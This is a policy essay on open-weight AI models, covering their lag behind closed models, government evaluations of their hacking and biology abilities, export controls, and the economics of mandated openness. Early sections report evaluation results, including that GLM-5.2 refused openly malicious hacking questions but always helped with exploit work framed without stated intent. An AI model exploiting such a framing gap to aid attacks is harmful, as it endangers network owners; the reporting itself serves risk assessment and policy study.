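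| Estimate by | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | General, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leading open models | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

All of these compare open models with closed ones that have been tested or put on sale. Developers may have had stronger models in private for some time, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer.

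### How dangerous are the open models?

The best evidence is on hacking. AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

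The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. This suggests that anyone with the weights can use it to attack small, poorly defended networks if they already have a way in. It doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the test network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

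Such an attack is cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed Claude models they resembled. A criminal who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude doesn't need a very reliable model, though V4-Pro was noticeably weaker on this test.

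GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't make much difference. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it work on ten of the Chrome flaws without stating a malicious purpose.

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed.

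Good advice may not be enough for somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). This fits the history of patents fairly well, since Winthrop Chemical couldn't make Bayer's drugs from the patents and machines alone.

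The trial is only partly reassuring. It could easily have missed a small benefit to novices, and the open models of late 2026 are considerably better than the closed ones they used in 2025. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may gain more from expert advice. Hacking has no barrier comparable to laboratory work, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer itself.

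### How long is it worth waiting?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed ones.

This suggests a rough way to choose a release date. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and uses these quantities:

- b, the benefit that the public loses for each month the developer keeps the weights closed
- h, the harm that the open model would do per month if the developer released it today
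- m, the rate at which defences catch up

After t months, the harm has fallen to h × e^(−mt) a month. Waiting another month makes sense as long as it prevents more harm than the benefit it gives up. The best date is when the two are equal:

h × e^(−mt) = b

t = ln(h/b) / m

Suppose the harm starts at eight times the benefit (h = 8b) and m = 0.25, so the harm halves about every 2.8 months. The best delay is then ln(8) / 0.25, or about 8.3 months. The table gives the total loss for different release dates in units of b, with harm summed over all future months.

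| Release date | Benefit lost by waiting | Harm after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Month 5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| Month 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Month 12 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 |

Releasing a few months too late does much less damage here than releasing immediately. If defences never catch up, m is zero, the harm stays at eight times the benefit forever, and no release date is safe. Biology may be closer to this case than hacking is, because a software company can send out a repair overnight, but people can't get immunity to a new virus that quickly. With m = 0.02, the best delay would be almost nine years.

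If a rival releases an equally capable model at month five, attackers can use that model from then on, so the harm happens whether or not the first developer releases its own. Keeping the weights closed after that, until month 8.3, would achieve little. The first five months of waiting would still have been worthwhile, since they cut the total loss from 32 to about 14.

Governments can influence some of these numbers. Defences may catch up faster if governments give defenders early access and help small organisations install repairs. Doubling m to 0.5 would halve the best delay to 4.2 months. Waiting may also do more harm than the formula assumes, because some losses can outlast the delay, as they did with wartime secrecy orders.

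Under the rule imagined earlier, publishing weights after twelve months would usually add little risk, as long as other developers keep releasing open models that catch up within three to seven months. But the rule could change that, because it would reward developers with protection against distillation. If some open models are catching up by distilling closed ones, effective protection would slow them down, and the weights published after twelve months would then give attackers more capabilities they couldn't already get from open models.

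### Will China keep publishing?

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A director at Z.ai said his company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model hosted in China. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote him in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* and also describe the government's reasons for favoring open models. Open models let developers around the world improve Chinese technology, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to the published weights. Chinese banks, ministries and armed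 forces can run the models offline, without relying on a company that might cut them off.

The Chinese government also worries about security. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that open models will alarm officials by helping dissidents, since the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China.

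Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would divide models into tiers. At a meeting convened in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers generally couldn't open technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

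These proposals resemble the secrecy screening of patent applications, except that officials would judge a working model instead of a description. They would need reliable tests. As The Wire China points out, a model that passes because officials set the threshold badly will spread around the world.

On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology. They wouldn't cover foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

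The draft targets top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes an outright ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Few companies would have published that technology even without a ban. More importantly, simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need a licence to post the weights of its next general-purpose model, but that the government would usually grant it.

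In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. The subtitle refers to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreigners. A government that built its services on Qwen could keep the version it had downloaded, but China could stop it from getting the next one.

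A Chinese retreat from open releases would also change the marginal risk of American ones. The best downloadable models would improve more slowly, and an American model published after a twelve-month delay might be well ahead of any other available. A government that had judged this delay safe because of Chinese competition would have to reconsider.

In its June letter to Anthropic, the American government restricted access to hosted models, which the developer could still monitor and withdraw. China's draft would leave hosted access alone and instead control the transfer of the technology. The Chinese approach makes more sense for preventing irreversible spread.

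### Which controls still work after publication?

The United States has not found a way to control published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. Cheung and Wang report that the government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The government later considered banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

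Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint is computing power. Copying a published model costs almost nothing, but training its successor takes thousands of advanced chips, and a country that can't buy them has to make its own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

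Liang's two years is hard to reconcile with Raschka's three months. Liang was talking to investors and may have wanted to stress how much money he needed. Test scores may also overstate the ability of models that learned from closed models' answers. Even if the controls have delayed Chinese developers by less than Liang suggested, a delay of a few months gives defenders more time.

Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model somebody can run. This limit matters for a foreign army or intelligence service that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, but little for a criminal who needs one attack to succeed and can rent enough computing power for a few dollars. To hinder such criminals, a government could make cloud companies check who their customers are, or forbid them to host a particular model. These rules would stop some careless users, but not people who own suitable machines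 or rent them in a country without such rules.

Sanctions against the developers have a different weakness. An article in Lawfare argues that sanctions, trade blacklists and prosecutions restrict what Chinese companies can obtain but don't change their reasons for publishing. Meanwhile, Chinese cities compete to reward AI developers, for example with vouchers for computing power. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

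Chip controls may even encourage open releases. As Webster notes, Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve all their customers while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on somebody else's machines. Tighter controls could therefore delay the next dangerous Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish it.

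## What would they do to competition and investment?

A developer that publishes its weights loses control of both the model and its price. Suppose a batch of requests costs $1 in computing, and the developer charges $5 for it to recover the cost of training. Once the weights are public, a cloud company that spent nothing on training can sell the same answers for $1.20. Customers save 76%, and start-ups can build products that used to cost too much to run. The developer has to cut its price or lose those customers, and either way it has less money for the next model.

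A developer that has to publish its weights will still train the next model if it expects enough profit. The hypothetical short-lived model was worth $7.7 billion to its developer if the weights stayed secret, and $5.6 billion if the developer had to publish them after a year and got nothing in return. If the model costs $3 billion to develop, including staff and failed experiments, the developer goes ahead in both cases. If it costs $6.5 billion, the developer goes ahead only if the weights can stay secret. A publication rule would therefore mainly stop projects with small expected profits. Many projects may fit that description, because competition between developers raises their spending and lowers their prices.

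### Open models as competitors

Open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues (2025) and Nagle and Yue (2025), as cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). Demirer and colleagues also found that open models' share of one online marketplace changed with their relative price and ability. This suggests that customers switch between open and closed models, so open ones probably limit what closed developers can charge.

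Most business spending on AI models still goes to closed ones. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates of what companies spent on access to models in 2025, made by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%, and Meta, best known for its open Llama models, 8%.

Shares of spending understate how much people use cheap models. If a request to an open model costs a fifth as much as one to a closed model, 8% of the spending pays for about 30% of the requests:

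(0.08 / 0.2) / (0.08 / 0.2 + 0.92) ≈ 0.30

The estimates also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. Even so, many customers who could have saved 80% chose not to, presumably because the closed models were more capable or easier to use. A rule that opened the frontier models would remove the difference in capability, so it would lower prices much more than today's open models do.

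### How bond investors reacted

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He used yields on US government bonds, the annual returns buyers get. In theory, long-term yields rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save and borrowers must offer them more. Yields should also rise if people expect a catastrophe that leaves nobody to spend the savings.

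Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added more open models, which gave him 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, relative to the general trend. The table gives his estimates in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

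| 30-year bonds | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When he pooled all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The difference between open and closed releases is the firmest result, but the rise after open releases is only borderline significant. He found no consistent evidence that the models' test scores, distance from the frontier or country of origin explained the pattern.

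This is hard to interpret because investors may expect open models to spread growth more widely or to be more dangerous, and either belief would raise yields. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead many ordinary companies to borrow for their own AI projects, whereas closed models mainly need investment from technology companies that already have plenty of cash.

The pattern could also be a coincidence. The 47 windows of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, but the period had only about 700, so the average day fell into about two windows. Björkegren's method separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add together. Interest rates also moved a lot in those years for reasons unrelated to AI. When he controlled for other economic news, the difference between open and closed releases remained, but the rise after open releases became harder to distinguish from the trend.

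Share prices would be better evidence about investment in training, but his results for them are too noisy to support a conclusion. In the most dramatic case, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its open R1 model. Investors evidently thought that a cheap, capable open model could reduce spending on chips. But a one-day fall in one chipmaker's share price doesn't show that open models reduce investment in the long run.

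### How the definition of "open" changes what developers release

A law that rewards or requires openness has to define it. Many companies call a model open if they publish its weights under a fairly permissive licence, even one that restricts some commercial uses. Under Singapore's governance framework, an open model comes with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a developer would respond to stricter and looser definitions.

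Their model has a developer with a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as law. They bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make the AI model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The quantities are:

- q₀, how good the developer's AI model is, and q₁, how good it is after the specialist has improved it (revenue equals q₁)
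- w, how open it is, from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open
- s, the developer's share of the revenue if it is closed
- e, the benefit to the developer's reputation from openness
- c, the cost of running it
- t, the openness at which the law counts it as open
- p, the penalty if w is below t

developer's payoff = (e × w + s × (1 − w)) × q₁ − q₀ × w − c × q₁ × (1 − w) − p (if w < t)

specialist's payoff = (1 − s × (1 − w)) × q₁ − (q₁ − q₀)² / w − c × q₁ × w

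As the developer opens the AI model, it gives up its share of the revenue for a smaller benefit to its reputation. It also has to pay for documentation and safety work, which is the q₀ × w term, but it spends less on running the AI model for customers. The specialist finds improvements cheaper because it can see and change more, but has to pay more of the running costs. Its best choice is:

q₁ = q₀ + w × (1 − s × (1 − w) − c × w) / 2

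The next table shows the payoffs from these formulas, before any penalty, for a weak AI model (q₀ = 0.1) and a strong one (q₀ = 1), with s = 0.5, e = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

| | Closed | One-fifth open | Half open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: developer | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Weak: specialist | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.144 |
| Strong: developer | 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Strong: specialist | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

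Without a law, both developers stay closed. Suppose the law defines "open" as half open. The weak developer loses only 0.015 by complying, so a small penalty is enough to make it open its model. The strong developer would lose money by complying. If the penalty is below 0.49, it pays and stays closed, so the government collects fines from it but gets no openness. If the penalty is above 0.49, it takes its AI model off the market.

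If the law defines "open" as one-fifth open, a penalty slightly above 0.25 is enough to persuade the strong developer to comply. A looser definition can therefore produce more openness than a strict one. But a developer that complies only because of the penalty will open exactly as much as the law requires. If the definition requires only weights, that developer will publish only weights.

A penalty can leave both sides better off. Suppose the weak developer gets 90% of the closed revenue instead of half. At half open, the developer's payoff is 0.067 and the specialist's is 0.092, both higher than the closed payoffs in the table. Without a law, the specialist can't safely offer that deal, because the developer could accept the 90%, stay closed and earn 0.089. A penalty of more than 0.022 would make staying closed less profitable than opening. Qiu and colleagues find this kind of mutual gain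 only for weak AI models. For strong ones, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist.

That conclusion depends heavily on the cost of opening. The formula sets the cost of full openness equal to all the revenue the unimproved AI model would earn, which seems far too high for writing documents and running safety tests. If opening cost a tenth as much, the strong developer would earn 0.30 at half openness, and a penalty of about 0.19 would be enough.

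Qiu and colleagues also take the AI model's initial quality as given, so they can show what a developer would do with a model it has already trained, but not whether the rule would have discouraged it from training one. They leave out competing developers and safety risks. They advise scaling the penalty to the AI model's performance, so that the strongest developers don't treat it as an ordinary business expense. By that standard, the European Union's exemption from paperwork for open-source models is a very small incentive.

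### Why companies open models, and when they stop

Many companies publish weights even though no law requires it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied their motives using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. The rest of the explanation, they argue, is that a company learns from what other people build on its open model. It can then make a better successor, which attracts more users.

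Volunteers who work on ordinary open-source software such as Linux improve the program itself, but people who adapt an AI model rarely improve the original. The company therefore has to wait until its next release to benefit from their work.

Jamison and Yu inferred these long-term benefits rather than observing them directly. They set the costs of openness so that their calculations matched what companies had done, then worked out how much the companies must have valued the future. If a company published its weights to please its government or undercut a rival, their estimate would include that motive as expected profit from better models.

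Some companies have more immediate reasons to publish their weights, such as selling customisation or reaching customers who won't send data to China. Meta started partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the original Llama weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked them. Meta tried to get the copies taken down, but that July it published the weights of Llama 2 itself.

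These reasons seem to weaken as a company's models improve. Jamison and Yu cite Habibi (2025), who found that the incentive to publish may decline as models approach the frontier. A company with a second-rate model can't charge much for access, so it gives up little by publishing. OpenAI's history fits this. It released its first GPT model openly and GPT-2 in stages, then kept GPT-3 closed. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, but according to Björkegren, observers pointed out that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful. In 2025 OpenAI again published a model's weights, those of gpt-oss, but kept its best models closed. Google does the same with its open Gemma models and closed Gemini ones.

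A mandate would therefore change little for companies behind the frontier, many of which publish already. It would mostly affect the few that have decided publishing isn't worth it, which also pay for the most expensive training. If their rivals had to publish too, each could study the others' models, and a company in second or third place might gain more from that than it lost by revealing its own secrets.

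### Making Google share

The closest modern test of forced sharing is the American antitrust case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays*, describes what Google must now give to "qualified competitors":

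- data from its index of the web
- data on what users search for, what Google shows them and how they respond
- search results and text advertisements, which a competitor can show its own users under a five-year licence

A competitor can use Google's results for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit then falls. This is meant to give new companies some revenue while they build their own search engines. AI companies can also qualify. But Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* points out that Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models.

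The case shows how slow forced sharing can be. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to postpone the data sharing until the appeal was over, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). That month the court appointed the three standing members of a technical committee to oversee the details (US Department of Justice (2026)).

In May, Judge Mehta refused the postponement because Google couldn't yet show harm from sharing that was still months away. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him saying that licence terms, privacy safeguards and the identity of the competitors were "far from established". The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a postponement (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*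 (2026)).

By then, 21 months had passed since the monopoly ruling, and no competitor had received anything. In that time, the hypothetical short-lived AI model would have earned about 85% of its expected value if its weights stayed secret, and a frontier model would be obsolete by the time a court moving at that pace opened it.

Google and the government are still fighting over the order. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google complains that the government's proposals for carrying out the order go beyond what the judge intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). They have agreed to ask for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

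Europe reached a similar result through regulation. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must do this, and included AI chatbots that offer search among the recipients (*Alphabet specification proceedings*). OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models secret, is among the companies that could benefit. Google sued in late September and asked the court to suspend the order, citing privacy (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)).

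Sharma, whose research had funding from one of Google's competitors, thinks the American order can work if Google has to supply fresh data and charge prices based on cost. He is less hopeful about the limits on Google's contracts, because Google can still pay to be the default search engine on phones. Better data won't much help a competitor that customers never see, just as free patents didn't help Bell's rivals sell telephones.

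Sharing search data is also easier to reverse than sharing weights, because the data goes out of date. If a court changes its mind, it can end the supply, and the competitors' copies lose much of their value. The 40% limit could carry over to AI if a government required developers to offer access to a hosted model instead of releasing its weights. A newcomer could use the frontier model for its hardest requests at first, then handle more of them with its own model each year.

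### Access without the weights

Ramzanali and Rajan propose "AI neutrality", a rule that would leave the weights with the developer. A developer that sells access to its model couldn't unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or quality, and would have to treat them as well as it treats its own products. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies shouldn't favour some websites' traffic over others'.

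Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose AI tool for programmers used an Anthropic model by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy the company, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and Anthropic's executives said openly that they didn't want to help OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that developers could do this less visibly, for example by slowing down a customer's service. They also point to investments that might tempt a developer to favour some customers over others. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models.

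Barnett (2026), a law professor, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that there is little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. He thinks regulators are treating AI companies much as the police in the film *Minority Report* treat people they arrest for crimes not yet committed. He examined the partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers and sees them as an efficient division of labour, in which the large companies supply money and computing power and the developers supply expertise. Most developers work with several large companies, so no single large company can easily shut out the others.

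Barnett adds that leading technology companies often lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. Figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite support him. OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting harm, since a start-up that loses access for six months may not survive until another company takes the lead.

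It is also easy to list fallen market leaders in hindsight. Google has dominated search for about two decades, and a judge found that it had kept its monopoly illegally. Barnett replies that AI chatbots are now challenging Google. That may be true, but the challenge took a long time to arrive.

The two arguments overlap less than they seem to. Barnett mostly writes about investments and partnerships, while Windsurf's problem was that its supplier was also a competitor. Barnett's case against breaking up partnerships is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that a developer should be free to cut off a customer suddenly. Still, one well-documented case is thin evidence for regulating a whole industry. A modest first step would be to require developers to give notice and a reason before cutting off a business customer, with exceptions for security.

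Neutrality would reduce the return on training much less than publication would, because the developer could still set its own prices. It would also avoid the risk of permanently releasing a dangerous model. The hardest question would be how to handle distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train its own. A developer may reasonably refuse to serve a rival that could do this, but it could give the same reason for refusing any customer it disliked.

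Barnett does want the government to act in one area, copyright in training material. He thinks stronger enforcement would lead to a working market in licences. It might also put new developers at a disadvantage, because they can afford fewer licences than OpenAI or Google.

### Who could run a released model?

Few companies could run frontier weights economically themselves. At the prices assumed earlier, the two machines needed for the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight model would cost about $23,000 a month, whether or not anyone used them. A law firm that now spends $2,000 a month on a hosted model would pay nearly twelve times as much, though it might still do so to keep its clients' documents private. A bank that spends $200,000 a month would be much more likely to save money, although it would probably need more than two machines.

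Everyone else would buy access from a company that hosts the model for many customers. Large hosts can serve each request at a lower cost because they can keep their machines busy. A machine that is in use 80% of the time costs a quarter as much per request as one in use 20% of the time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have the customers and the data centres, and each designs its own chips. They could start selling access to a newly published model within days and would owe its developer nothing.

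The large cloud companies would also lose something under a mandate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, so those stakes would lose some of their value. Google would have to publish its own best models, which Amazon could then sell. Customers and smaller hosts would gain from the extra competition. Ramzanali and Rajan noted in January 2026 that GPT-5 was natively available only on Microsoft's cloud, whereas any host could offer it if its weights were public.

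The effect on newcomers would depend on what they make. A start-up like Windsurf would benefit, because no developer could cut it off from a model that dozens of hosts were selling. A start-up that trains its own models could learn from the published weights or build on them, but it would also have to compete with them. Today, if its best model is six months behind the frontier, it can sell access at a discount. If every frontier model became free on the day of its release, almost nobody would pay for the start-up's model. If frontier models became free twelve months after release, the start-up's model would still be ahead of the free ones.

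Under the rule imagined earlier, cloud companies could not host the model until the developer's three-year hosting right expired. During those three years, the rule would mainly benefit organisations large enough to run the model themselves, and the law firm would keep paying the developer's price.
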